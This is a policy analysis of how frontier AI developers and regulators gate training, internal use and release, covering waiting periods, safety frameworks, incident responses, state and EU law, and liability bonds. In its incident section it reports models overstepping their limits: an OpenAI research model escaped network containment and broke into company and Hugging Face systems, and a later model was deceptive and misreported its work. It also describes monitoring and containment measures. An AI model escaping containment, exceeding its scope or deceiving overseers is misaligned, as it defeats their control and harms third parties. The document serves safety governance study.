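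Lifland obtained similar results for two earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They are also based on a wait that begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The agreement with Gould and Bostock is weak confirmation, because both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

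That modelling depends heavily on assumptions about research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result will matter outside the experiment. In this variant, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month shift is nearly five times as long as the delay from a 60-day wait. Both models assume that computing power grows by about 180% a year regardless of AI progress. If a wait made investors spend less on computing, the real delay could be longer than either model would predict.

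A rule that applied only to "significantly" better models could also provide less time than these simulations suggest. If the threshold were a 10% gain on some scale, four successive gains of 3% would exceed it in total without triggering a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small gains count together. Under this proposal, the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and may use the model only for safety testing until the waiting period ends.

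#### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, the company would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days, even if all progress halted during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests that this estimate was, if anything, too favourable to Anthropic. The same arithmetic gives 360 days for a 60-day wait, far more than the simulated 126, so the delay gained depends heavily on whether research really stops during each wait.

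Three extra months are valuable compared with full speed, but Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic could also stop. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about what rivals would do and how likely a catastrophe is, and a better simulation of waiting periods would not settle those questions.

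Lifland is more positive about the 14 days, partly because Anthropic gets to practise the method, but wants a longer wait. The AI Futures Project had suggested in August that companies use for AI research only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It has also proposed limiting the computing power for that research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year, though they expect even that to be too little to prevent an AI takeover. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such caps about as good as waiting rules or slightly better. They would ideally use both, since a cap slows research at once and a waiting rule has more effect later.

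Either kind of rule requires someone to check what the company's computers are doing. A company could keep its promise on the machines that auditors see while using the new model for research on machines they don't see. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay to internal use needs audited records of how a company uses its computing power.

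#### What happens during the wait

A delay reduces risk only if people use it to find or fix something. Suppose a serious fault takes 30 days of testing to appear on average, with the same chance of appearing each day. Testers would then find it within 14 days 37% of the time, within 60 days 86% and within 90 days 95%. For such faults, extending the delay from 14 days to 60 helps far more than extending it from 60 to 90. But annawang points out that more capable models may have problems that take longer to surface, for example when many copies work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks. The proposal therefore starts with a delay of 10 days, which could rise to 90.

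Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and meanwhile found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Lifland's modelling suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, so its main value is probably the security fixes.

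Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each capability level for longer. In the model's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also slowing capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point, even under the best rule tested. Like Gan's earlier figures, these depend on an assumption about how productive safety research is.

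In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards against ordinary users, it should certainly not let the model shape the next generation of AI. He also expects progress to speed up, so the same number of days between internal and public models would mean a growing gap in capability.

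The argument gives a better reason to stop than to proceed. If a model causes serious trouble in public use, that is strong evidence against trusting it with AI research. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the proposal but doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe for self-improvement. Most tasks that public users give a model are unlike training its successor, and a model with hidden aims might have little reason to act on them in an ordinary conversation. Public release also adds a risk of misuse that a purely internal waiting period avoids.

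### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Economists have studied the value of waiting before adopting new technologies in general. In the 2024 paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. Society learns over time whether it is harmful, and if it is, some sectors that have switched may be unable to go back. In their model, the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later, as the absence of harm makes people more confident that it is safe.

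Their most surprising result is that faster growth in the new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The main condition is that the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

As a simplified example, suppose using a technology for one year is worth 1, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will cause an irreversible loss of 30. Waiting a year reveals whether it is dangerous. The wait gives up 1 and avoids an expected loss of 3, for a net gain of 2. If the technology is three times as productive and the possible damage also triples, the net gain from waiting rises to 6. If the damage stays at 30, waiting gives up 3 and avoids an expected loss of 3, so it has no net gain.

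For frontier AI, the condition is plausible for some harms. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws is more useful to defenders but also more dangerous if attackers use it. The condition is less plausible for harms such as faulty advice, which may become rarer as models improve.

The example also assumes that a year of waiting always reveals whether there is a danger. If it revealed a danger only one time in four, it would avoid an expected loss of 0.75 and would not be worth the loss of 1 from the delay.

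Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly if they do not bear all the damage. Restricting every sector equally helps but is generally not enough, because sectors where harm would be worse should wait longer. Amodei's waiting period applies this principle within a single company, since it delays the use of a new model for capabilities research but allows its use for safety work from the first day.

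## How frontier developers stage training, internal use and release

Amodei's waiting period would apply at one gate, between finishing a model and using it to build the next. Developers already have many other gates, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. A gate has up to six parts. Something triggers the decision, such as a date, a test score, a planned release or an accident. Someone gathers evidence, someone decides, and someone else may be able to object. The rules may specify what happens if the evidence falls short, and the stage may be reversible once it has begun.

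A gate between phases can include a demanding test and still fail to prevent harm. A test just before public release can't prevent damage that a model causes while its developer is still testing it internally, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026. A gate also has no effect if the developer doesn't act on a bad result.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are much alike on the last part. They run their strongest models on their own computers and can withdraw them quickly. Withdrawing a model ends the stage, but it can't recover stolen weights or undo a cyberattack that has already succeeded. The table compares the other five parts in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

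| Part of the gate | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Risk Report falls due every three to six months, with updates in between for some models | A model reaches an alert level, set below a critical capability level | A model reaches a High or Critical capability threshold |
| Evidence | A written argument about the risk from all deployed models | A safety case for release, and for large internal use of some models | Capability tests and an assessment of safeguards |
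| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| Who can object | A trust that can request outside review; staff, through a reporting channel | Internal councils, and outside experts if Google consults them | A safety committee of the board |
| If the evidence falls short | Anthropic may pause, but promises to do so only under narrow conditions | Release waits for an adequate safety case | Release waits; at the Critical level, development also needs safeguards |

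### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The levels were modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for the safeguards it had ready, even if ordinary competitors kept going. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was heading towards catastrophe.

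Anthropic keeps a public log of later versions of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, it disclosed several lapses under the first version. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic ways to draw out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The omissions matter more than the delay, because they make a model look further from a threshold than it is.

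The 2024 rewrite also widened the exception based on competitors' actions. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it split its threshold for automated AI research into a lower level, fully automating entry-level research work, and a higher one, dramatically speeding up AI progress. On 14 May, it narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand, excluding sophisticated insiders in general rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. It activated ASL-3 for the first time eight days later.

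By February 2026, the lower research threshold had become hard to apply. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a comprehensive rewrite.

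Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the general promise to stop with duties to plan and report. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on all its deployed models, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. Anthropic still promises to delay development, but, as TIME reported in February 2026, only if its leaders both consider the company to be ahead in the AI race and think the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise would not apply if they thought Anthropic was slightly behind a rival, however high they thought the risk.

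Anthropic has since revised version 3 four times. In April it clarified that it can still pause even when the policy does not require it to. Later that month it gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In May Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest.

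Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 29 months and then five in less than five months. Frequent revision is reasonable while people are still learning what to measure, but a threshold limits a developer only if it stays fixed from the time a model approaches it until someone decides whether to proceed. The April revision shows how much a definition can matter. The higher research threshold concerns AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Doubling each researcher's productivity, which might well happen sooner, would not be enough.

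METR recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is close to that threshold, though part of the speed-up may come from more computing power or staff. METR's range of plausible speeds is so wide that Anthropic could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not.

#### A goal and a risk report

Some of the roadmap's goals are easier for outsiders to check. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 for testing its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, it wanted an internal method that found the classifiers' weaknesses at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers from April to September. This result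 is useful evidence for a gate because it concerns how strong an attack the safeguards have faced. But Anthropic could have missed the goal and still released a model, because meeting it was not a condition of release.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes a series of linked claims about misalignment. It says that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. This is evidence transfer, so it can be no stronger than the case that the new models resemble the old ones. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case that experience would help least.

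### Google DeepMind's alert levels

Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, describes *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert level below each one to leave a safety margin. When a test result reaches the alert level, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response.

Once a model reaches a critical level, Google requires a *safety case* before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that the risk of using a system in a particular setting is acceptable. In September 2025 Google extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This addresses part of the risk that checks before release miss, because such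 a model could do harm without ever having an outside user. Google has also written that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### OpenAI's rules for training and use

The two thresholds in OpenAI's framework apply at different stages. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model still under development reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, which senior management can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions.

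OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It also says that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

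#### Safety cases for a model still in training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

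A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because training changes the model. When a run starts, the developer can test only the current model, but the run is meant to make it more capable. An argument based on the current model's good behaviour may therefore fail partway through the run. Restrictions on the model are a firmer basis if the developer has tested them against something as capable as the model it expects at the end.

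OpenAI takes roughly this approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes three stages (research, internal use and external release), with a safety review before each move to the next. The fullest news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the main protection changes between stages.

OpenAI does not think alignment alone can prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of containment. It also uses teams of its strongest models to search for ways to escape this containment.

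Internal use removes much of that isolation. Staff can give the model access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code, a step OpenAI calls a major change in risk. OpenAI therefore needs evidence about the model itself before allowing internal use. It tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves, and checks how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to catch if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. OpenAI continues to monitor all internal work in which the model uses tools.

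Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on its models, and has outsiders test the most capable ones. It also reviews alerts from the internal stage, which is how one stage should inform the next. But employees' ordinary work reveals little about deliberate misuse, so that evidence has to come from the outside tests.

In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) grouped the evidence into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and *adversarial auditing*, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has limitations. Using all three guards against a weakness that only one method has, but it helps less if a model can recognise all three as tests.

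OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards even if they cause no damage, and any employee can propose publishing an incident. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides. That group is internal, so outsiders cannot assume the published incidents are a complete record of near misses.

### The proposal of 30 November

OpenAI then proposed rules for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that these limits should be "evolving" and that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026).

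To measure progress, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the i-th word or word fragment that actually came next, and N the number of fragments:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a neutral tester could compare different companies' models using text that none of them were trained on. The tester would need to correct for differences in how the models split text into fragments.

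Perplexity has a serious weakness as a trigger for a safety gate, because it is an average and a dangerous skill may affect very little of the text. Suppose only one fragment in 100,000 depends on the skill, and a new model raises the probability of predicting that fragment correctly from one in 1,000 to one in two. Perplexity falls by only about 0.006%. A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, without changing its perplexity. Perplexity could help compare the general pace of progress, but a gate for a particular danger would still need a test for that danger.

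Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, or what would happen if one did not. They do say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible criterion, but someone still has to decide how much undetected activity is too much.

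Downes, a writer on education technology, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair for now, since no company would have to do anything differently, but it is too harsh on the second principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a rule required developers to demonstrate safety, inconclusive tests would stop them from moving to the next phase, whereas they could proceed with the same results if critics had to demonstrate danger.

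### What the gates did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but its tests could no longer clearly rule this out. Anthropic still released the model, but with classifiers aimed at such weapons and tighter security for its weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. This was the cautious choice, because Anthropic did not treat an inconclusive test as grounds for weaker protections.

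OpenAI's first stop followed an accident in July 2026, when one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity test. The model broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It let each workload resume only after examining it separately.

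A second warning came from capability tests, which led OpenAI to determine on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Work could resume once it met stricter requirements for isolation and monitoring, and safety research was to move to the new systems first. The largest run also had to wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests, though OpenAI did not quantify how much would be enough.

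OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored all training and testing in which models used tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Unmonitored work adds exposure to risk without adding much evidence. OpenAI estimated that the wider monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. That is a substantial amount for a company competing on computing power, and it shows that a gate can require significant computing resources as well as paperwork.

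OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools on the day it first thought the model might qualify. When a model is still improving, tightening controls at that point is a better rule than waiting for proof.

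In another containment failure on 20 September, an agent in a training exercise found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and blocked the route in two independent layers.

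The pause came about two and a half hours after the alert. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was such an alert, they missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI has since described a central control system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this would have made little difference if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. A safety margin has to allow time for the decision as well as the shutdown.

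OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that safety head Saachi Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

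A comparison with the previous model is easier to make than an estimate of absolute risk, and in this case it stopped a release. If every new model had to be at least as well behaved as the last, the rate of misbehaviour per use should not rise. But total risk could still rise if the models were used more or if each new model could do more damage when it misbehaved. The comparison also takes the first model's level of risk as its baseline, whatever that level was.

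Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run until January differs from these cases because no failed test or accident appears to have forced it. Late in November the company added a pause on the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The training delay is easy to observe from outside because it has a planned end date. The delay would be stronger evidence of a working gate if Anthropic also named the security result required for training to start in January.

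Of all these decisions, the ASL-3 activation followed most directly from a published threshold. The others depended mainly on an accident, a comparison with an older model or the judgment of executives. It is reassuring that people stopped when something worried them, even where no rule clearly required it. But a gate that depends on judgment is hard to rely on in advance, especially if the next decision is more expensive.

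### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can reduce that dependence if they see the evidence before the company decides what to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

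OpenAI announced a broader but more limited arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. If a delay means a warning appears after a release, it can influence only the next release.

Comparing these evaluators to bank examiners overstates their power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a critical finding, which may embarrass the company enough to influence a decision, but neither arrangement lets an evaluator stop a training run or release. Evaluators may also worry about losing their access, since the company grants it. Even so, an evaluator with broad access could at least tell outsiders whether the company followed its own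 rules, which outsiders mostly cannot judge from a system card.

As another check, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of a Risk Report even if management doesn't want it, but this power does not let it veto the next model. After the July accident, METR and the safety group Redwood Research wrote their own reports on what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Such reviews can improve the evidence for later gates, but they start only after a failure.

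### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers internal use, which rules that apply only to release would not. But it mostly enforces disclosure and the company's own promises. It does not set a maximum risk or require a state official to approve the next model.

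New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require published frameworks and shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit could reveal that a company had skipped a gate, but perhaps not until several models later.

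The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a legal gate. A company that signs it may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the large-scale risks are acceptable. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The company makes the determination itself and largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the European Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn under the AI Act.

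These duties continue after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment under EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training makes a model more capable, or if connecting it to new tools increases the risk. That is a sound trigger, because exposure can change without the release of a newly named model.

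A gate also needs a specific definition of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both parts describe recognisable events, but they differ enormously in severity. A model that stole a small sum would need a very different risk budget from one that nobody could ever shut down.

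### No running total

None of these schemes tracks total risk across stages. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each decision covers a single model or a single use of it. The EU requires a judgment on each model, with periodic updates. A developer could pass all of these checks without anyone adding the risk it accepted this year to the risk it accepted last year.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to estimating total risk because they cover all its deployed models together, but they do not add up the risk over time. Suppose each quarterly report gave a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in the next quarter. The combined chance over five years would be about 9.5%, even though every report gave the same low figure. If the reports came every six months and each gave 0.5% for the next six months, the five-year total would be about 4.9%. A finding that risk is "low" therefore cannot be included in such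 a total unless the report also states the period it covers.

Verbal estimates are also a problem because readers can attach very different numbers to the same words. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean a 0.5% chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 75% of the time. The remaining risk is then about 0.13%. Another might read the same words as 5% and 55%, which gives about 2.3%, or 18 times as much. If the ceiling for the whole programme were 2%, the first reading would leave most of the allowed risk for later models, while the second would already exceed the ceiling.

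## Money set aside against harm: escrow, bonds, insurance and safety budgets

A developer that underestimates its risk may also be *judgment-proof*, the legal term for being unable to pay for the damage it causes. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent a harm that would cost more.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and a release carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $0.5 billion because it can lose no more than its assets. A safeguard that costs $1 billion and halves the chance would save society $2.5 billion on average, but it would save the developer only $0.25 billion. A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people.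 Damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

A company that could pay today may have spent the money by the time victims win their case. *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations* (2002) reviews rules that make potential polluters show in advance that they can pay. Governments adopted these rules because so many companies had abandoned their obligations.

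### Escrowed liability step by step

Under escrowed liability, money is set aside against harm from a staged release. Anyone designing such a scheme for frontier AI would have to borrow rules from bonds in other industries.

A regulator or independent assessor should set the deposit, because the developer gains from a low figure. The assessor estimates the worst plausible loss to outsiders during the stage, and the developer pays that amount to a third party before the stage begins. The agreement has to define the covered harms narrowly enough for an arbitrator to recognise them, for example losses from a cyberattack that the model carried out. It also has to cover harm that occurs during the stage but is discovered later.

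The third party pays victims when the arbitrator finds that the model caused a covered harm. Victims get their money sooner if they do not have to prove that the developer was careless. They may still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which can be hard if an attacker used several models.

The third party should release the deposit only once enough time has passed and the developer has shown that its monitoring would have detected the harm, that it has investigated any incidents, and that its safeguards have withstood outside attack. The third party keeps part of the money for late claims. The assessor then estimates the worst plausible loss for the next stage, based on that stage's new users, permissions and model.

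The following example has three stages and assumes that tying up money costs the developer 10% a year.

| | Stage 1: 50 partners for 3 months | Stage 2: 500 organisations for 6 months | Stage 3: general release for 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | $400 million | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Carried over from the last stage | none | $270 million | $1.5 billion |
| New money | $400 million | $1.73 billion | $10.5 billion |
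| Cost of tying up the deposit | $10 million | $100 million | $1.2 billion |
| Paid to victims | $30 million | none | not yet known |
| Kept for late claims | $100 million | $500 million | not yet known |

In the first stage, the model damages one partner's systems, and the victims receive $30 million. The second stage has ten times as many organisations, so the deposit would rise to $4 billion if the worst loss grew in proportion. But the developer fixes the fault and shows that a new limit on permissions stops damage from spreading between customers, so the assessor halves the deposit to $2 billion.

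General release exposes the model to strangers who want to misuse it, and the assessor first puts the worst loss at $40 billion. The developer cannot raise that much, so the release does not go ahead. The developer then spends $500 million on stronger safeguards and outside tests, and the assessor lowers the figure to $12 billion. The developer can raise this amount, and tying up $12 billion instead of $40 billion saves it $2.8 billion a year.

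The deposit can also make the developer's decision depend on its private estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer expects to earn $150 million from the second stage after the cost of tying up the money. It goes ahead if it sees a 1% chance of losing the whole $2 billion, an expected loss of $20 million, but waits if it sees a 10% chance, an expected loss of $200 million. The assessor does not need to know the developer's estimate, but a developer that is wrongly confident will also go ahead.

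A deposit also cannot replace a limit on the probability of harm, because the right amount would be the same $2 billion whether the chance of the worst loss was 1% or 20%.

If a solvent company already has to pay for all the harm it causes, a deposit gives it little extra incentive to prevent harm. The deposit mainly guarantees that the money will be available and imposes a cost on the company from the first day. If it replaced ordinary liability, it could weaken the incentive, because the company would owe nothing for harm beyond the amount deposited.

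### Environmental assurance bonds

The closest model for such a scheme comes from environmental economics. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, asked how an authority should treat an activity so new that nobody can attach probabilities to its effects. Its familiar parts have a record, from which the authority can calculate an expected cost. For the unfamiliar parts, Perrings uses what the economist G. L. S. Shackle called the *focus loss*, roughly the worst outcome that people would not find very surprising. The bond at time t depends on the sum of the two:

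bond(t) = f(expected cost of the familiar parts + focus loss of the unfamiliar parts)

Here the function f increases with the estimated cost. The focus loss depends on how believable an outcome seems, which can change even if its probability doesn't. Perrings suggests that the Chernobyl meltdown may not have changed the probability of a similar accident at similar plants, but it made people much readier to believe one could happen.

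The authority revises the bond as knowledge improves, which gives the company a reason to do research. At an interest rate of 5%, a $500 million bond costs the company $25 million a year. Research that halves the bond saves $12.5 million a year, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. A profit-seeking company keeps funding research until another dollar of it would save only a dollar in bond costs.

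The bond also affects when the company launches. If the activity would earn $15 million a year before the cost of the bond, the company can afford a bond of at most $300 million. If the bond is larger, the company continues its research or gives up. Perrings compares this to a job search, in which someone keeps looking until an offer is good enough.

The bond's weakness is that the company gains only from research that makes the activity look safer. Perrings expects privately funded studies to understate environmental costs, and would use the interest on the bond to pay for public research. An AI developer would have the same incentive, so the assessor should give more weight to tests that the developer neither designed nor chose.

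Costanza and Perrings, in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), developed the idea into a general system in which a company deposits enough to cover the worst plausible damage and gets money back as evidence lowers the estimate. This works well if the worst case is expensive but the company can pay for it. The deposit must cover that damage in full, however unlikely it is. If an assessor finds it plausible that an AI system could cause human extinction, no deposit is large enough, and the rule becomes a ban until research makes that outcome much less plausible.

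#### Objections and the record of mine bonds

In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy looked for the limits of such schemes in labour economics research on bonds that workers forfeit if they neglect their duties. One danger is that whoever holds the bond may invent a reason to keep the money, though having a neutral third party hold it reduces this risk. Another is that many companies cannot raise the money, however safe their plans are. For frontier AI, this would favour the largest developers, although a small developer could pay an insurer or bank to guarantee the deposit. The law may also limit what a contract can make someone forfeit.

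Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond covering the cost of restoring land before they mine it, and regulators release the bond in steps. They can return 60% after the company has refilled and reshaped the land, and more once plants have taken hold. They keep the rest for at least five years after the last planting work, or ten in dry regions. Each release depends on a result that an inspector can see, and the final wait leaves time for late failures to appear. An AI deposit could follow a similar schedule, but checking a model for hidden flaws is much harder than checking whether grass has grown.

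Some mine bonds have been far too small. When the operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million, and the clean-up cost well over $150 million. Much of the cost came from contaminated water, which the bond did not adequately cover. An AI deposit would also fall short if the assessor missed a type of harm.

Regulators also let some large coal companies *self-bond*, or promise to pay without setting anything aside. In 2015 and 2016, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these promises between them. The companies later replaced most of the promises with firmer guarantees, but until then the public had little protection. A frontier developer could similarly argue that it is too valuable to need a deposit. But a serious accident would also frighten its investors and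 customers, so its value might collapse just when victims needed the money.

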